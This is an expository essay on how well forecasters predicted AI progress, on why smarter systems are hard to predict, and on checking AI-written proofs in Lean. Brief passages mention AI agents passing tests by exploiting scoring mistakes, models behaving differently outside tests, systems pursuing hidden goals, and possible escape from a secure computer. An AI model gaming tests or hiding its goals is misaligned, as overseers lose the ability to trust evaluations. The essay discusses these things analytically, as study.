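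### The forecasts about mathematics

The largest error concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000 as the most important unsolved ones in mathematics. People had solved only one. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median date for AI solving an open problem of this class was about 2054. OpenAI released its solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. A proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge found by working with Claude, followed in November.

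The expert panel came closer. In 2025, its median member gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and a quarter of the experts gave less than 30%.

Doubt that AI would soon solve a Millennium problem lasted until shortly before it did. In June 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best model had scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of previously unseen research problems. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), top human and AI forecasters that summer gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem during the year. Todd had estimated a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted it. When he did so in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure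 fantasy".

One such surprise does not prove that a forecast of 5% was unreasonable, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But forecasters have been surprised in the same direction repeatedly over several years, which is harder to attribute to chance.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and also answered shorter-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes for the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. On the AI questions, both the superforecasters and the specialists had put low odds on what happened.

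| Outcome | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four outcomes were far from independent, because the same improvement in language models produced all of them. The table is therefore evidence of one large misjudgment about language models, which was more severe among the superforecasters than among the specialists. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the specialists' figures a chance of about 1 in 500.

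The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Specialists expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by then, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that extended the current trend and one that assumed no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule. The choice of questions somewhat favored the rules, because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not occur.

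### Forecasts that were too fast, or about right

*AI 2027* is the best-known scenario that predicted faster progress than most people expected. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, compared its quantitative predictions for 2025 with what happened. They expressed each result as a pace, with 1 meaning exactly on schedule. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario predicted that a leading company would reach $500 billion by June, and OpenAI reached it in October. The rise took about six months instead of two, roughly a third of the predicted pace.

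Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, rose especially slowly. The scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. Its authors also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year compared with $18 billion.

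The 65% figure depends on choices the group disclosed. The group averaged by category, while averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The 80% time horizon grew at 66% of the pace in the group's published graph, but that graph contained an error. Growth was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the group's actual model. With more data, the group raised the overall figure to about 75% in July and put it at 70% to 90% in August. The group later found in a revision that the speedup of research by AI had moved ahead of the scenario by November.

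Heads of AI companies and other prominent figures have made bolder predictions, and several have failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists four misses among five settled predictions:

- The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expected computers to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90% of code in 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce that year.
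- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of it.

The one correct prediction was a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, the result that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. The site picks the most attention-grabbing claims, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Todd judges the company leaders more favorably, and thinks that anyone who took their predictions for the next six months and allowed six to 18 months for them to come true would have done pretty well.

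A survey of 421 people who follow AI closely produced more accurate forecasts for 2025, based on Epoch AI's comparison of the median forecasts with the year's outcomes. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
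| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the current rate | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted the FrontierMath result almost exactly, while the expert panel's forecasts for that benchmark were years too late. They looked only one year ahead, which is easier, and many of them extended recent trends. But they overestimated how much the public would worry and, despite their enthusiasm, predicted only half of the actual revenue.

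Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on GDP and total employment by now, and they were right. In March 2025 Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. Some people can still be affected more than the average, though. In August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) linked to a report of a Stanford study in which entry-level employment was down 19% in the fields AI affects most. The same page has a report that Meta abandoned a plan to cut some teams by 60% and rely on AI agents.

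### Why the forecasts missed

Todd traces many of his own errors to a change in the trend. Progress sped up in 2024 and the faster pace continued, but in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

The panel's time-horizon forecasts look like a stronger case of this. The experts expected the 80% horizon to grow from 1.5 hours on April 20 to 3.4 hours on December 31. That means doubling about every seven months, which was METR's rate for the whole period since 2019. If the 80% horizon instead doubled every 89 days, as the 50% horizon had among models released since 2024, it would reach about 11 hours by the end of the year. Giving the old trend some weight was sensible in early 2025, but by April 2026 the faster one had lasted about two years.

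People also misread percentages. Todd had not fully appreciated that when progress is exponential, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who counts percentage points would expect the same step to raise a score from 10% to only 12%. Scores can keep doubling only while they are low, because they cannot exceed 100%. The S-shaped curve behind Epoch's index behaves similarly at low scores and flattens out at high ones.

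The best score on the FrontierMath benchmark was 2% before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, 24% afterward, and 40.7% by the end of 2025. A forecaster could have assumed that 2026 would repeat the gain of 2025, either in percentage points or in ability, with scores following an S-shaped curve as ability rises.

| Score taken as the start of 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2026, same gain in points | Forecast for the end of 2026, same gain in ability |
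|---|---|---|
| 2% | 79% | 96% |
| 24% | 57% | 60% |

The actual score was 94% by September. Only the forecast that combines the curve with the lower starting point comes close, and that starting point counts o3's jump as part of the year's progress. A forecaster who started from 24% would have been far too low with either method. Interpreting percentages better would not have been enough, because reaching 94% also required faster progress than there had been since o3.

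Outdated baselines also made the revenue forecasts too low. The survey gave respondents a combined revenue figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December the total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

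Todd's forecast about Millennium problems was wrong partly because he thought there might be a wide gap between solving difficult problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having a new insight. He also didn't expect FrontierMath to saturate so soon. The 94% score and the Navier–Stokes solution came in the same month. Suspecting this gap was reasonable, since developers need known answers for reinforcement learning. But programs can check new proofs too, so skill at hard exercises may carry over to open problems more easily in mathematics than in other fields.

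### What a good record is worth

There is little evidence that forecasters who were right about benchmarks are more reliable about superintelligence. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of long-term risk. In the survey for 2025, people who expected machines to outperform all workers by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than other participants did, but were about as accurate.

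Forecasters can agree about benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Erdil's date is later because he thinks benchmarks measure less of what matters, not because he expects slow progress on them. Even if both men had forecast FrontierMath scores perfectly, that would not settle their disagreement.

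Skill at forecasting technology may not carry over to other subjects either. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, which correctly forecast that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents. He also predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would take about 5 × 10^25 operations. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, counts these technical predictions as successes but notes that most of his predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture failed. She argues that these forces increasingly determine how AI develops. Anyone forecasting when superintelligence will arrive has to predict some of them too.

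The record weakens one common argument for expecting superintelligence late, that careful forecasters and large groups of researchers expect it late. Those groups have predicted slower progress than occurred on nearly every measurable question about AI ability. Correcting for that bias would make their dates earlier, but there is no sound way to say by how much, because nobody has checked a forecast of superintelligence against an outcome.

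### Whether AI forecasters help

AI systems can now make forecasts themselves. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026, and by 0.26 in the latest contest. Wilson (2026) finds in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the latest lead is far too small to distinguish from chance. In that contest, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The choice of bots mattered, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

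The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically level with superforecasters on another test, ForecastBench. But the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI that follows market prices will change its forecasts whenever the market overreacts to news. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is fair.

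Alexander accepts that AI now matches the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but he calls AI progress an anomaly where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail. The AI forecasters shared in the 5% estimate for a Millennium problem. He also reports that about a year ago, AI systems at the time did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask such questions about AI timelines.

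Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. For advances made after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time when choosing which of four methods had worked. When asked whether an advance would happen by a certain date, it was right 49% of the time, less than the 57% it would have scored by always answering "no". On average, it predicted that advances would come 9.5 months later than they did. For example, it predicted November 2029 for a finding about opioid drugs that researchers had published by December 2025. Giving models more of the earlier literature helped but did not remove the problem.

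Part of the lateness probably comes from the study's design. Every advance with a date had happened by March 2026, so a model that sensibly spread its predictions over several years would look late. LLaMA 3.3, an older model and the worst of the six at choosing methods, scored best on dates because its predictions fell closer to that period. The yes-or-no result is better evidence of weakness, but many of those questions depend on narrow details, such as whether a drug will have a particular combination of effects in mice. Forecasting when AI will reach a broad level of ability is a different task. The six models also did not include the strongest ones of late 2026.

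## Predicting a system that reasons better than its observer

People could correctly forecast when AI will reach some level of ability and still not know what a particular system will do at that level. If the system reasons better than they do, they cannot work out its choices by asking what they would choose themselves, though they can sometimes predict the result of those choices.

### Vinge's principle

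The idea takes its name from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. When he tried to write about a mind far beyond the human level, the editor John Campbell rejected the story and told him nobody else could write it either. An author cannot give a character better plans than the author can think of, even if the story calls that character a genius.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, from a reference site on AI safety, applies this to any domain too complicated for perfect play. There, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997:

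1. Suppose an observer can predict Deep Blue's move in every position.
2. The observer can play the predicted move in a game of their own.
3. Anyone who always plays Deep Blue's moves plays as well as Deep Blue.
4. The observer therefore plays as well as Deep Blue.

An observer who could predict a stronger player's every move could play equally well by copying those moves. Since a weaker player can't play equally well, they can't predict every move. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) uses the same proof by contradiction for superintelligence.

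This proves only that the observer cannot predict every move. A weaker player may guess most of a stronger player's moves, since many positions have only one sensible reply, and still lose because of the few they miss. Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict a superintelligence better than chance.

The proof also concerns what an observer could do, and the observer may not do it. In an example from a comment on the essay *more on predicting agents*, Alice favors teamwork and Bob favors independence. Each can predict the other perfectly and still wrongly prefer their own strategy.

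A commenter on Arbital objects that a person could find Deep Blue's exact move by doing its calculations on paper. This is true, but Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second, and a person examining one position a second would need about six years to reproduce one second of its work. The principle therefore applies to observers who have limited time and no machine to help them. An observer can also predict a program by running a second copy of it, and developers do something similar when they test a model before release, but the tests cover only the situations they think to include.

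### Why the outcome becomes easier to predict

As the gap in ability grows, an observer becomes less sure of the stronger player's next move and more sure who will win. Writers on AI safety call this combination Vingean uncertainty.

Chess ratings put numbers on the second half. In the Elo system, a win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. If d is the difference between two players' ratings, the weaker player's expected score per game is:

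expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

For a gap of 800 points, 10^(d/400) is 100, so the expected score is 1/101, or about 1%. That is about one point in a hundred games, such as two draws and 98 losses.

| Rating gap | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |
| 1,200 | 0.1% |

Stafford reports in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that the highest chess rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, while the best programs are above 3600. With a gap of 718 points, the Elo formula gives Carlsen an expected score of about 1.6 points in a hundred games. This figure is rough because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs. The formula uses only the two ratings, so it gives no information about the next move.

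To be sure of the outcome, an observer must know more than how likely each move is. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines assigning a probability to each of Kasparov's possible moves, then having a computer pick moves at random with those probabilities. He would predict the computer's next move just as he predicts Kasparov's, yet he expects Kasparov to win easily.

Suppose that on every turn he gives a 2% chance to moves that look dreadful. Over 40 turns, the computer has a 55% chance of playing at least one of them. Kasparov might play one too, but only if he had seen that it was better than it looked. Kasparov's opponent should therefore be more worried after he makes a strange move, whereas one from the computer is probably a blunder.

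### The conditions, and what happens without them

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, compares predicting a better reasoner to being driven to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict a single turn but confidently expects to arrive. That confidence is justified only if the passenger knows that the driver wants to reach the airport, plans well enough to do so and knows the city. Similarly, an observer who expects a chess program to win must know that it is trying to win and that it is strong at chess. Chess also has fixed rules, which limit how the program can win.

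AI systems' abilities are so uneven that a system that excels at one task often isn't good enough at another. Someone who knew only GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect FrontierMath score would have expected far too much of it on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

If the rules are not fixed, a system may achieve its goal in a way that defeats the observer's purpose. Discussing Jeffrey Heninger's essay *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a commenter lists ways to get a high score without playing well, such as hiring a professional, reprogramming the machine or opening its back to switch on bigger bonuses. An observer who predicted that the display would show a high score could be right in every case. AI agents have already passed tests by exploiting mistakes in the scoring program.

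Predictions suffer most when the observer doesn't know the system's goal. Suppose a chess program is 800 rating points stronger than its opponent, but there is an even chance that it is trying to lose. If it can lose as reliably as it can win, its expected score is about 50%, the same as against an equal opponent. The observer can predict neither the moves nor the result. Making the program stronger does not help, because it only becomes better at achieving whichever result it is aiming for.

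Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal themselves, but the developers of a language model reward certain results in training and then have to infer from its behavior what it has learned to pursue. Yampolskiy adds that people may know a system's goal only in vague terms, such as making the world better, which could describe a huge number of different outcomes. Even when the goal is precise, most ways of achieving it could have harmful side effects, and being confident that the system will achieve its goal is little help in predicting them.

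Observers can predict some things about a system without knowing its goal. Yampolskiy quotes an Arbital example in which people find an alien machine with superconducting cables. They could infer that the machine moves electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for. Systems with very different goals may also need similar things, such as energy. Yampolskiy also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggests that people could predict what the world will look like after a superintelligence is created from the values of its creators. That works only if the creators manage to give the system their values.

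### Closed and open domains

Chess is a closed domain because its rules define every possible action. White has 20 legal first moves, so an observer who knows nothing else about a program can give each one a probability of 5%. Sometimes the observer can show that every available move is harmless without knowing which one the program will choose. Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible therefore does not follow for a system whose possible actions people can list and check.

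The physical world is an open domain, where nobody can make such a list. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of an air conditioner. People in the 11th century would have understood cooling a house with river water, but they would not have recognized a drawing of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because they lacked the physics that explains why it works.

An observer's surprise at an event can be measured with the same formula as a language model's loss on a token, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A chess move that the observer gave a 5% probability has a surprise of 3.0. An action that the observer never considered had a probability of zero, so its surprise is infinite. A forecaster can set aside some probability for "something else", but that does not help anyone prepare for a particular strategy.

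A domain is more open when people know less about it. Human psychology is complicated, and people keep discovering surprising ways to influence each other, so an observer should expect to miss some of the options. Chemistry is much better understood, so an observer can expect that even a superintelligence would be unable to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents.

### Cases that test the principle

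Yampolskiy offers the rule of thumb that surprise grows with the difference in intelligence. Tic-tac-toe is an exception. There are at most 362,880 orders in which players can fill the nine squares, and an ordinary person can learn to play perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against them. But a real machine that plays tic-tac-toe could also act on the physical world outside the game. An Arbital article describes one that turns its circuits into a radio and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

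A weaker system can also surprise people if it searches among possibilities they rarely consider, so a surprising action alone is poor evidence of superior intelligence. Suppose a strong player makes odd-looking moves 2% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time. An observer who is 50% sure that a player is strong should be only 9% sure after one odd move. If a long record had already made the observer 99% sure that the player was strong, the same move should lower that only to 91%. A strange proposal from an AI system therefore deserves more attention in a field where the system has a good record than in one where it has none.

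A system may also know that someone is trying to predict it. In rock-paper-scissors, even a superintelligence cannot out-guess a player who chooses among the three options at random with equal probability. Nobody can predict the moves or the winner, although the random player needs no intelligence. A robot with a fast enough camera could still win by watching the player's hand as it forms the shape, because it would see the move instead of having to predict it.

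*more on predicting agents* models an agent's behavior as a polynomial and assumes that the predictor can fit only polynomials up to a certain degree. If the predictor can draw only straight lines and the agent follows a parabola, a line through two observed points will be wrong almost everywhere else. A more complicated agent is harder to predict, whatever its goal. An AI model that can tell a test from ordinary use is more complicated in this sense, because it may behave differently outside the test.

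### Chaotic systems

A superintelligence might have less of an advantage than its name suggests, because some things are hard for any mind to predict. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) bases this argument on chaos theory, since small uncertainties grow exponentially in a chaotic system. For example, after about ten days, a detailed weather simulation becomes less accurate than a guess from historical averages.

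Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, it has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, so an error the size of an atom has become the size of a disk. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely would let an observer predict only about four more bounces.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman extend the argument to long-term planning. They expect AI to be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive, because a company's fortunes over several years depend on many unpredictable people. As evidence, they cite Swedish army entrance tests, on which men who later ran large companies had scored 0.85 standard deviations above average and future doctors 1.2, although the executives went on to earn three times as much as the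 doctors. This is weak evidence about AI, since pay depends on many other things and both groups are within the human range. They also write that reinforcement learning has had very limited success outside games and other simple settings, which is no longer true.

The main reply is that an agent can often control a system it cannot predict. Professional pinball players avoid the chaotic parts of the board by catching the ball with the flippers and sending it up ramps that return it to them. The writer Gwern, quoted in the discussion of Heninger's essay, says that they can play for days without losing a ball. Acting fast enough can also remove the need to predict. A pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over, but it stays upright if its pivot vibrates fast enough.

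*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would also rule out successful planning by humans. The essay argues that the amount of predictable structure people have not yet found is what matters, and that nobody has shown this amount to be small.

These replies show that chaos does not place a general limit on ability, but control requires a way to act. A commenter on the pinball essay points out that even an infinitely intelligent Go player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones. Another replies that an AI competing with people only has to outperform them, and that people are giving AI systems more stones.

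Geopolitical forecasting offers a direct test of whether AI performance has a ceiling near the level of the best people. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at it. The reply *AI is not normal technology* predicts that it will. In Metaculus's contests, the best bots have almost caught up with professional forecasters. If the ceiling exists, the bots should stop improving near that level, but the results so far don't show whether they will.

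### Computationally hard problems

Another argument for limits comes from the theory of computation. For some problems, the work needed grows exponentially with the problem's size. Checking every combination of n yes-or-no choices takes 2^n steps, so a computer a million times as powerful can handle only about 20 more choices. Ramez Naam has argued that most interesting problems are of this kind and that extra intelligence therefore brings small gains. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, also considers hardness a better guide than intuitions about intelligence to what AI can do.

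In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern disputes three premises of the argument: that most important tasks are hard in this sense, that a better agent can solve only slightly larger versions of them, and that solving slightly larger versions brings only slightly larger benefits.

The traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard example of a hard problem. Researchers have nevertheless found exact solutions for up to 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. The problem's theoretical hardness concerns methods that always find the best answer, even in the worst case, which practical users seldom need. Users can also change the problem, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor to guide a robot that sees poorly.

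Chess and Go are hard in this sense too, and programs play both far better than people. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that the same limits may apply to human brains. To outperform people, a machine would need only better rules of thumb than the ones they got from evolution.

A commenter on Gwern's essay calls computational hardness a decent guide to what a system can do, especially for approximate answers to average cases, and notes that simulating quantum mechanics is difficult. Hardness is a reason to doubt that a system will solve a given problem exactly at every size, but it does not show that people are already close to the best possible performance.

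### Slow experiments

An AI system that has identified a question may still have to wait for the answer. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei suggests thinking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce. An air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots. Similarly, particle physicists have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Experiments on cells have to wait for the cells to grow, and clinical trials need patients and legal approval. If a drug took two years to design and eight to test, instant design would cut the total only from ten years to eight.

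Amodei still thinks that more and better researchers could make the most important discoveries in biology at least ten times as often. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing method CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes in general. Greater intelligence might have supplied that missing idea sooner. Over time, it could also get around some of the other limits, for example by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells.

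In an online discussion of Amodei's essay, critics argue that he still overestimates these limits. One doubts that anyone can confidently rule out a way around them, since AI could put more intellectual work into a problem than civilization has ever put into one. Another thinks that humanlike robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a similar reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite the two decades it took to develop self-driving cars as evidence of a speed limit. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the group blames the delay on machines learning inefficiently from data. The comparison shows that two decades is not a minimum, though it is somewhat unfair because a teenager has already spent years learning how the world works. Learning more from each observation would reduce the number of experiments needed,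 but it would not make a five-year survival study end sooner.

### Forecasts that hold up on either view

People who expect superintelligence to be enormously powerful and people who expect it to meet limits early agree that it must obey the basic laws of physics. It will not send a message faster than light, and its computers will need some minimum energy to erase information. These limits still leave a great deal of room for improvement. For example, a commenter on Amodei's essay estimated that an Nvidia chip introduced in 2020 used roughly ten million times that minimum energy per operation.

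Some forecasts about groups of cases are also reliable when the individual cases are unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson point out that people can predict the statistics of many chaotic systems. Likewise, a company can use a sample of jobs to estimate how often an AI system will succeed at a type of work, without knowing whether it will succeed at each job. The estimate stays useful only while the work and the system's behavior remain similar to those in the sample.

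Both views also suggest that superhuman results should generally come earlier in fields where a system can test its ideas in seconds, such as mathematics and programming, than in fields where it must wait years to see whether patients recover. The two sides disagree about how long progress in the slower fields will take, and the order could change if AI finds a good substitute for the slow experiments.

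Forecasts of the particular method a system will use are much less reliable. If an engineer cannot think of a way for a system to escape from a secure computer, that is some evidence that no known method would work, but little evidence about methods people haven't discovered. Intelligence alone also doesn't justify predicting that a superintelligence will escape, because that depends on what the system is trying to do and on whether the computer gives it any way to act on the outside world.

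## Checking answers that people could not have produced

People who cannot predict how an AI system will solve a problem may still be able to check its solution. They don't need to know where the answer came from, so checking works as well on a lucky guess as on reasoning that no person could have followed. But only some kinds of question have answers that people can check this way, and people now ask AI systems many questions that don't.

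### Why checking can be easier than solving

A person trying to factor 8,051 might divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and each later prime, succeeding on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The gap grows with the size of the number. Multiplying two 300-digit primes takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer does in an instant, but finding them from their product by trying each prime in turn could take about 10^297 divisions. Faster methods exist, but even the best known are far slower than multiplying.

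The general question, known as P versus NP, is whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve (张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*). Nobody has settled it, but most specialists expect the answer to be no. In November 2026, Scott Aaronson put the chance of a no at 96%.

Some precise questions have answers that no known method can check quickly. A delivery company can add up the length of a proposed route in seconds, but it has no fast general way to confirm an AI system's claim that no shorter route exists, because the claim is about every other route. A claim that White can force a win in a chess position is similarly hard to check, because White needs a good response to every move Black could make.

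Other answers can be checked only slowly, as in medical trials, or cannot be checked completely. A government that adopts a policy never sees what would have happened without it, and a company's strategy may fail only because a competitor responded to it.

### What a proof checker does

A program can check a mathematical proof. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a fairly small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and previously proved theorems.

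To prove that the square of every odd number is odd, an author first defines an odd number as one that equals 2k + 1 for some whole number k. The author then has to find a whole number m for which (2k + 1)² = 2m + 1, which takes some thought. If the author supplies m = 2k² + 2k, the proof assistant's kernel can confirm the equation by routine rearrangement. If the author supplies m = 2k² + k, the kernel rejects the proof.

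The same procedure works on proofs that nobody could read. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote a Lean version in 11 days, largely by itself, with 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had started a human effort to formalize the proof, describes running the check. His own computer ran out of memory, but he completed it on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

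Anyone who relies on such a result has to check what the proof assumes. Lean lets an author mark a gap as admitted or add a new axiom, so a proof can pass while depending on something unproved. The university course notes *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* teach students to find such cases with a command that lists every axiom a theorem uses. The kernel can also contain errors, and developers have fixed one that could have let a false proof through. Mathematicians can reduce this risk by exporting a proof to an independent checker.

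### Whether the formal statement is the right one

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but it cannot check whether that statement is what the author meant. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then a^n + b^n does not equal c^n. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

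A mistake that makes a statement false does little harm, because nobody can prove a false statement in Lean if the kernel works properly. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. For example, "every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 7" is true because there are no such primes, and Lean would accept a proof of it. An author who accidentally wrote an impossible condition into a theorem could likewise prove it without proving the intended result.

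A person who knows Lean can usually spot either mistake in a short statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. One Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines just to state. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, with about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked them all, and he considers the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, since a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably make the theorem false. But the proof gives less protection against mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove.

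Shared libraries reduce how much people have to read. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that once researchers add a definition or theorem to Lean's mathematical library, everyone can use it, which makes later projects easier. Experts check the library by hand, and a statement written entirely in its terms may need only a few new lines.

Sometimes the formal statement deliberately covers less than the paper. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October, and according to Xena, the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves a 1960 conjecture in algebra in full generality, but its Lean theorem matches only a corollary. OpenAI had not said otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have thought that Lean had checked the full result. Three papers in the same release that had no Lean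 code have since been retracted because of a sign error, the kind of mistake Lean's kernel catches.

The difference between paper and code can also be harmless. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle with n on-off switches. It holds that the time needed to solve the puzzle must grow exponentially, roughly doubling each time some fixed number of switches is added. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) compares the running times in OpenAI's two versions:

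- Paper: 2^O(n log log n / √log n)
- Lean: 2^O(n (log log n)² / √log n)

The Lean version is slightly slower, but in both versions the exponent divided by n approaches zero as n grows, so either one is enough to refute the hypothesis. For Anthropic's proof, AI models compared the Lean statement with the printed one. Anthropic kept the file with the statement short so that people could repeat the comparison.

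### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for computations that use addition and multiplication. It concerns how hard it is to compute two quantities from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20 × 20 table, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10^18 products. A shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand operations. The best known method for the permanent takes roughly 2^n operations for an n × n table, so adding one row and one column roughly doubles the work.

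The mathematician Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no good shortcut for the permanent exists. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the number of operations that Anthropic's proof shows to be necessary as at least:

exp(c × (log n)^(4/3))

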